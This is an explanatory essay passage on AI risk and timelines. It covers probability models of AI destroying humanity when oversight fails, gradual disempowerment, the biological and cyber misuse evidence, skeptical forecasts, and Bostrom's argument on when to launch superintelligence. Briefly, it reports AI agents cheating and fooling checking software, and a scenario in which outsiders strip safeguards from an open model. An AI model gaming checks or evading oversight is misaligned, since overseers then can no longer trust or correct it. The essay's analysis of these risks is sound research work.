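- With **alignment**, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
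- With **oversight**, some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

By "destroying" humanity they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The model treats the four stories as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up:

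P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Every probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues work through several other sets of guesses:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
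|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Mainly trusts alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mainly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, so we cannot use the model to determine how large the danger is. It is more useful for showing what someone must believe to hold a low estimate. If there is an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban stops dangerous AI, alignment and oversight together must work in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

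Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the safeguards are related, so someone with no idea whether each will work should expect a higher risk than the 6.25% that simple multiplication gives. In an invented example, controlling AI is equally likely to be easy, so that each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of working, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard considered alone still has a 50% chance, but the risk that all four fail is the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, or about 33%. If one safeguard has already failed, the problem is probably hard, and the next has only an 18% chance of working. The formula allows for this only if people lower the chances they give the later safeguards.

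The risk could also be lower than the model's estimate, because humanity might survive another way. The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. If half the systems were aligned and they all bargained peacefully, people might end up with about half the resources, which most of us would prefer to a coin toss between everything and nothing. People would do worse if the systems fought, or if the aligned ones were weaker. Cappelen and colleagues agree that their estimate is strictly an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high.

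Each story has its own difficulty. A ban has to hold everywhere, even though any country that broke it could gain a great deal. Alignment has to survive competition for resources and people's attempts to keep AI under control. One critic points out that countries also have conflicting goals and rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, which would not be true of humanity and a far more powerful AI.

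Oversight has to work for a very long time. If the risk of disaster were only 0.1% a year, the chance of one over 1,000 years would be about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an annual risk of no more than about 1 in 20,000. AI could help by making other AI safer, and if the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so smoothly, because each new capability could bring a dangerous period before safety methods caught up. The long-run risk depends heavily on which pattern is right, and there is little evidence either way.

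One story coming true can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, but they do not propose letting accidents happen.

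### Losing influence gradually

An AI takeover is only one route to disaster. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups the ways AI could lead to human extinction by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, whether it is a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how that could come about. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments rely on people's labour, spending and taxes. In the US, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

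If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, a company that insisted on human workers and managers would lose business to one that did not. As wages shrank, people would have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that had grown rich from AI could use their money to shape laws and public opinion, making it easier to reduce people's influence further. All this could happen without any AI deceiving anyone, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

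People could still live well for a while on a basic income or income from shares in AI companies. Their standard of living could even rise while their share of economic power fell towards zero. In a worse scenario, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

One objection is that voters would see this coming and could tax AI and share the proceeds while they still had the power to insist on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the pressures reinforce one another. A government that protects human jobs may fall behind one that doesn't, and companies that profit from replacing people will lobby against the protection. These pressures make resistance difficult, but it could still succeed. Democracies have taxed powerful industries before, and a country made much richer by AI could afford generous support.

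The damage would become permanent once people had no bargaining power left. In the past, even brutal governments needed workers and soldiers, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI replaced those workers and soldiers, such a system could survive. Strikes and boycotts would achieve little, and people could no longer regain bargaining power by making themselves useful.

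### Harms that reinforce one another

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes one that does not depend on runaway AI. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. Even then, he argues, catastrophe is plausible if three claims hold: AI causes several kinds of harm, these harms are much worse in combination than they would be if they occurred separately, and the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

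The first claim is the easiest to support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, and lower wages or higher unemployment. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which did not need modern AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

Harms could make each other worse. An epidemic might kill 100,000 people on its own, and a cyberattack on hospitals might kill 1,000. If the attack came at the height of the epidemic, far more than 101,000 people may die. If false reports had also persuaded half the population to refuse a vaccine, the epidemic would last longer and leave the hospitals exposed to the next attack.

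A disaster of this kind becomes permanent only if it destroys society's ability to repair itself. Recovery from a cyberattack takes engineers and money, and recovery from an epidemic takes public trust. Several crises at once could exhaust all three, and the survivors might face an irreversible collapse or accept a dictatorship that promised order and never gave up power. But interactions can also be helpful. A frightened public may finally pay for better defences, and AI that finds software flaws can help to fix them. Bales deliberately focuses on cases where the harm outweighs the help, so his model gives a reason to investigate the danger but little evidence of how probable it is.

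### Biological and cyber misuse

Biological weapons are probably the most worrying form of misuse, because a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it. The fear is that AI will give people with little training an expert's skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others also had leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off.

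Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But AI may have helped with some of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

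The trial is reassuring about those models when used by beginners working alone. Only nine people finished, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence of tasks. It also did not test how much AI can help a trained biologist, and the models are now well over a year old. Many participants got stuck because the AI gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, which better models might not do.

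Even a pandemic that killed billions could leave survivors who rebuilt. The damage would be more likely to last if there were repeated releases of pandemic weapons. Suppose 20 groups could make such a weapon, and each had a 1% chance per year of releasing it by design or accident. The chance of at least one release would be about 18% a year. With 200 groups it would be about 87%, and civilisation might never have time to recover between releases. Better vaccines, air filters and early detection would make each release less deadly, so permanent damage depends on these defences failing to keep up with the weapons.

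AI is further along in computer security. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

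The clearest example of a discovery that is both an advance and a danger came that December. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics. Finding them is a mathematical achievement, but it could also show attackers how to read or forge messages that people believe are secure.

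The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

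Finding such flaws early can make everyone safer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. Willison (2026) quotes a response arguing that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. The December findings are more of a problem because they concern cryptography already in use. The outcome so far has depended on the discoverers choosing to warn people, and, as the joint statement notes, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

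Most damage from cyberattacks can be repaired. Engineers can replace a broken encryption algorithm, though they cannot restore the secrecy of messages that an attacker has copied. To derail civilisation, a cyberattack would have to destroy the means of recovery or lead to something worse, such as the theft of a weapon or an AI model.

### Power in the hands of a few

A small group could also use AI to take power and keep it. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule a country has needed thousands of others to fight, collect taxes, run the power stations and inform on their neighbours, and any of them could refuse. AI that did these jobs would remove that check. Bales notes that it would also make opponents easier to find, because facial recognition can already identify protesters on a scale that human observers could not.

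The same change makes such a regime hard to reverse, because loyal AI would close off the usual ways dictatorships fall from within. Rival countries are the main obstacle to permanent rule over the world, and Bales's model assumes that they will continue to limit one another. Rapid acceleration could weaken that limit. A one-year lead puts a country 2% ahead if technology improves by 2% a year, but makes it 4,096 times as advanced if technology doubles every month. Even a large lead would not guarantee control, because the rival might steal or copy the technology, or attack before the gap became too large to overcome. The would-be rulers would also need AI that reliably obeyed them, since they could lose power along with everyone else if they got its goals wrong.

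## The case that AI progress will stall or change little soon

Most of the benefits and dangers described so far depend on AI becoming much more capable and very widely used. Some sceptics doubt this will happen soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that too many things would have to go right for it to happen before 2043. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but think its effects will spread only as fast as organisations can change.

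### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten steps that must succeed before AI can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, so multiplying the ten probabilities gives the chance that all of them succeed.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
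| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not cause a long delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause one, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not cause one | 70% | 0.47% |
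| Pandemics do not cause one | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression does not cause one | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps reduce the chance to about 1.1%, and the five possible interruptions reduce it further to 0.4%. Ruling out every interruption would therefore raise the estimate to only about 1%, while assuming that all five technical steps succeed would raise it to 38%.

The learning step is there because people learn most skilled work by doing it, sometimes over decades, and each attempt builds on the last. An AI chef would be no faster than a human chef at baking a hundred soufflés one after another and improving the recipe each time. If AI had to learn every job this way, a system invented in the late 2030s would still be in training in 2043.

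The lowest probability, 16%, is for running costs, and it depends on a comparison with the brain. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had earlier estimated that the brain does 10^15 to 10^16 calculations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by about 1,000, because one experiment needed roughly 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. They then multiply by 100, because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and computes even when it does not fire. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, which would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023.

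That cost has to fall about 100,000-fold. If chips become 10 to 100 times better, AI would still have to match a person with only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the brain's computation.

The estimate for chips and power averages seven equally likely scenarios. The chance of success is 98% if AI needs fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), 34% if it needs 10 million wafers and 100 large power stations, and below 1% in the two hardest scenarios.

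War and regulation are the most serious interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mainly because China might invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They think such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying transformative AI past the deadline, so the overall chance of a delay from war is 30%. AI progress could also make war more likely, because a country that expected to lose its exports and military standing might attack while it still could.

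### Does multiplying the steps work?

Multiplying the probabilities in almost any long list of uncertain steps produces a small number. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by imagining six hurdles and giving him a 50% chance of clearing each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably a strong one, so his chance of clearing the sixth should be higher than 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this example and say they avoided the mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed. Without that assumption, for example, they would have put the chip and power step well below 46%.

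Critics doubt that they adjusted enough. If AI becomes cheap because it needs very little computing, it probably needs few chips as well. Ruling out the two hardest chip scenarios would raise the average from 46% to 64%. The estimate for war has a similar problem, because a world that had massively expanded chip production would probably depend less on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate for war might be too pessimistic.

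Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips, and very capable AI can manage with mediocre robots. If five independent factors are each equally likely to turn out better or worse than average, the chance that all five turn out better is about 3%, but the chance that their total does is 50%. Sanders replied that the method uses conditional probabilities, which take earlier successes into account. This accounts for links between steps, but not for the possibility that AI could succeed without completing one of them.

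The list also includes five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. One critic added three: an international race, a breakthrough by early AGI that is brilliant but expensive, and an investment boom. Suppose each has a 5% chance of rescuing a world that would otherwise miss the deadline. The chance that at least one does so is 14.3%, and the total becomes

(0.99 × 0.143) + (0.01 × 0.377) = 0.145,

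or about 36 times the original estimate. With a 1% chance for each event, the total would still be about 3%. These figures may be generous, because a world that missed the deadline might miss it by decades. But Sanders agreed that including such events was "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers.

Some steps also matter less for whether AI is dangerous than for whether it replaces workers. An AI that cost $10,000 an hour couldn't replace most workers, but it might still design a weapon. Removing the steps for running costs and robots raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 4%, and removing the step for chips and power as well raises it to 9%. Even if these low estimates are right, AI that could do serious harm may arrive long before AI that could do everyone's job cheaply.

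### The same steps with other numbers

The next table repeats the calculation with less pessimistic inputs. The two middle columns are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2100, by which time they assume learning speed will no longer be an obstacle.

| Step | Original, by 2043 | Moderate, by 2043 | Optimistic, by 2043 | Original, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
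| Algorithms | 60% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 80% | 95% | not needed |
| Running costs | 16% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Robots | 60% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 65% | 85% | 99% |
| **Technical steps together** | **1.1%** | **18%** | **55%** | **57%** |
| No delay from regulation | 70% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| No delay from war | 70% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
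| No delay from pandemics | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| No delay from depression | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| **All ten steps** | **0.4%** | **11%** | **40%** | **41%** |

Every input in the optimistic column is at least 80%, but together they give only a 40% chance of transformative AI by the deadline. This supports the general point that an ambitious goal with many requirements is easy to miss. But the same method can produce 0.4% or 40%, so the case for a figure below 1% depends on the individual estimates.

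### The technical steps in late 2026

Several of those estimates now look too low. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that the necessary algorithms would arrive in time because AI still struggled with walking, driving and radiology. AI has since taken over most of the coding at the companies that build it, and the tasks it can complete have grown about seven times longer each year, by METR's measure.

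Learning speed also looks like less of an obstacle, at least for work on a computer. Language models train in months on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a skill one system learns can be in every copy the next day. Models found weaknesses in internet cryptography without a thirty-year apprenticeship. Jobs that require slow or risky practice in the real world are harder for AI to learn. Sanders gives the example of a swimming teacher, since nobody would let thousands of untrained AI systems practise on children.

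The estimate of running costs has probably held up worst. Even in 2023 there were signs that the brain was a poor guide to how much computation AI needs. If driving takes 1% of the brain's capacity, a self-driving car should need at least 10^18 calculations a second, but one critic put the real figure at about 10^14. Sanders thought this was an excellent argument, but pointed out that the cars still handled unfamiliar situations much worse than people did.

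More recent trends support the same conclusion. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that chips were giving about 27% more computing per dollar each year. Together, these trends would cut costs about 3.2-fold a year. A 100,000-fold fall would then take ten years, so AI would meet the target around 2033, counting from 2023. The efficiency trend may not last, and it comes from tasks that AI can already do, but 16% is still hard to defend.

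Robots have further to go. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but transformative AI would need robots that could do nearly every kind of physical work. Sanders argues that better AI won't be enough, because robot bodies are also a problem. Plenty of people would operate a robot remotely for low pay, yet in 2023 hardly any companies were hiring them to do so, which suggests that the robots' bodies were too limited even with a human in control.

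Sanders thinks he and his critics disagree most about how much early AI will speed up the remaining steps. Steam engines helped mine coal for more steam engines, and computers helped design better computers, but neither caused a sudden jump in growth. He adds that millions of clever people could already work on AI research if anyone were willing to pay them, so human-level AI at human cost might not change much. Critics reply that such AI could work around the clock, and companies could copy it instantly. If the critics are right, the later steps become much easier once the first few succeed.

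### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Their argument doesn't require any of the technical steps to fail. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also suggest that anyone who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it, because it does not depend on AI being weak.

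*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. Invention produces a better language model, innovation turns the model into a legal research tool, and diffusion is the tool's wide adoption by law firms. Recent progress in generative AI has mostly been invention. In slides of the same title, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. A model can do very well on a test and still be of little use to a business, which may need it to work with old software, protect confidential records and almost never make certain mistakes.

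Diffusion is slow partly because the largest gains come from reorganising work around a new technology. Factories first used electric motors just to replace steam engines, and only later redesigned production to take full advantage of electricity. If a new AI model could double the output of every office, but offices took twenty years to reorganise around it, their output would grow by an extra 3.5% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far more gradual than a sudden doubling.

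In 2016, for example, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. Seven years later, American regulators had approved about 200 AI tools for radiology, and the world was short of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote the founder of a radiology AI company, who interviewed and hired 25 radiologists and found that their chief complaint was having to restart their computers several times a day. The founder explains that the job includes talking to doctors and recognising rare conditions from a single earlier case. Hospitals also guard their data and differ so much that software that works in one may fail in another.

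This slowness is also one reason Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. They argue that companies and governments would not give a system control of anything important until it had worked reliably where mistakes mattered less, so people would have many chances to notice misalignment. To prevent misuse, they trust defences outside the model more than those inside it. A request to an AI for a persuasive email may not show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

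This argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and power stations, which have good reasons to be cautious. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research long before anyone else sees it. OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face without society having to adopt them first. Criminals can also adopt new tools faster than a hospital can replace its old software, so slow diffusion may delay defences more than attacks.

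Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasise both problems more. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Their latest statement came in November 2026, when they launched a research organisation with the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover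 from harm, the most neglected.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task AI still can't do, then train the next model on the recordings. If AI could also manage other AI, a new company might not need to reorganise human staff. It could compete with firms that were slow to change, as online shops did with department stores. Licensing laws, legal liability and the need to win customers' trust would still slow AI's spread in medicine or banking, but probably much less in software.

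### Power, chips, data and money

AI may spread slowly even if it keeps improving, but physical and financial limits, such as the supply of electricity, could also slow the improvement itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that AI might need from less than one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, to more than 10,000. The United States generates about 500. A nuclear plant takes about a decade to plan and build, a gas or coal plant about four years, and a wind or solar farm about two. One hundred gigawatts of new capacity could cost $1 trillion.

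Chip production may be even harder to expand quickly. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $200 million, and ASML had built only about 150 by late 2022. The world was then producing about 2 million of the most advanced wafers a year. In one of the harder scenarios that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider, AI alone would need 200 million a year. If AI needs far less computing, existing factories might be enough.

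Data could also run short, because the internet contains only so much good writing. Companies can instead train AI by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check. But *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, describes how this could disappoint, because each field needs its own checking software and AI may learn to fool the software instead of mastering the task. The agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments show that such fooling does happen.

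The financial limit is easier to measure. In November 2025 the bank J.P. Morgan warned that the AI industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10% return on its investments through 2030, according to This Week in NLP (2025). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the four companies planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, much of it on AI.

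Revenue is growing quickly too. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would give one company $68 billion in annual revenue, roughly a tenth of J.P. Morgan's target. But the target has presumably risen along with the spending, and Anthropic still made an operating loss.

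Spending cannot keep growing at this pace for long. Another three years of 80% growth would take the four companies' annual total above $4 trillion. When spending growth slows, AI progress will probably slow too, because companies have relied on ever more computing power to train better models and run more experiments. Better algorithms could partly compensate, but researchers also need computing power to find them.

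### What an AI winter could look like

An AI winter is a period when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapse, as happened in the 1970s and the late 1980s. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, progress flattens by late 2026 because companies run short of data and investment. The leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run in 2027, which brings only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep using the coding assistants and research tools they already have. By 2028 investors are cautiously returning, as they did after the dot-com crash.

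Investment rose in 2026, and AI kept improving quickly. A crash could still come, and it would be more painful the more companies borrow to build data centres. But it would do little to reduce what AI can already do, since models and algorithms would still exist if the companies that made them went bankrupt.

The scenario has a second ending, in which the big training run succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, with safeguards to prevent misuse. Within months, outsiders remove the safeguards, and criminals use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. AI in this ending is still far from superintelligent, and progress had seemed to be stalling only a year earlier.

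## The case for building superintelligence soon despite the risk

If AI progress stopped for good, nobody would die in an AI disaster, but people would still die of other causes. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly of old age and disease. Bostrom argues that anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence has to count these deaths too.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die during a bypass operation, but will probably die within months without one, and a successful operation would bring many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to one that opponents sometimes make with Russian roulette, a game that anyone can survive by refusing to play. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that everyone dies if anyone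 builds superintelligence, he argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

People who die one by one can leave descendants, unlike people who all die at once. Bostrom deliberately sets this difference aside by taking a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

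### The 97% threshold

Suppose we must either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

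Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 0.971.

Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone at once is below about 97%. At 90%, for example, people would gain 100 years of life on average.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

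x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The threshold remains fairly high even if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives:

| Years left after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
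| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

### How long to wait

In reality, people could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Suppose that the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r. If the launch happens after t years, life expectancy today is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the number of years people live while they wait for the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years of life that follow.

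Take a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so that r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. Waiting is worthwhile until the gain in safety no longer makes up for the deaths during the delay. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the risk at which that happens:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r) = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 0.19

The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from 50% to that level:

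t* = ln(p₀ ÷ p*) ÷ r ≈ 9.4 years

This is the formula in Appendix A of Bostrom's paper, rearranged, and his results for this case also show 9.4 years. Other waits turn out as follows:

| Wait | People alive today who die first | Risk at launch | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 12% | 30% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 39% | 6% | 813 years |
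| 30 years | 53% | 2% | 668 years |

Waiting 30 years makes the launch much safer but leaves people worse off, on average, than launching immediately, because more than half of them die before the launch.

The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1 in 40 is 2.5% a year, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of the world's population, since most people are still far from old age. At a steady 0.75%, the best wait in this example would be about 20 years. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years.

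The best wait also depends on how quickly safety improves:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
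| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, apparently a misprint, because his formula gives 31.4.)

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, a year's wait cuts a 50% risk to 49.5%, which is too little to justify waiting while 2.5% of people die. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to about 1% in 20 months, after which further waiting gains little. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

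### Impatience and caution

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year of life now. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, which makes each year of life count about 3% less than the one before. At that rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the original 40 are worth about 18, so the go/no-go threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises again and the effect of impatience reverses. Impatient people prefer to wait for more safety when a launch brings only longer life, because most of that benefit is far off, but they want to launch sooner if it also makes life much better straight away.

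The next adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula in which each extra year adds less value than the last:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here x is the discounted and quality-adjusted length of a life, and a higher γ means more caution. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics. A person with that value would refuse the coin flip if winning doubled their lifespan, but accept it if winning multiplied their lifespan by more than about 2.6. Anyone who would still refuse is more cautious than the model assumes, and should want to wait longer.

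The next table applies these adjustments one after another to the example with a 50% starting risk. The waits are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Risk at launch | Highest acceptable risk if safety never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
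| Plus life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| Plus moderate caution | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

The best length of wait changes by only a few years, but the highest acceptable risk changes a lot. The argument for waiting about a decade is therefore more robust than the 97% figure, at least if safety improves by about 10% a year.

### Who gains most from hurrying

Some people have more reason than others to want an early launch. In the example without discounting, someone with ten years to live should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait nearly 13 years. A real 20-year-old could reasonably wait even longer, because their risk of death will stay low for decades. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose and more to gain.

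Many philosophers are prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view probably makes the best launch date for superintelligence earlier, because it gives more weight to the old, the sick and the poor. People in poor countries are younger on average, but their life expectancy is so much lower that they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

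The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that the real misfortune is dying sooner. That view would give more weight to the young and favour a considerably longer wait. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want more time. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

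### Pausing just before the launch

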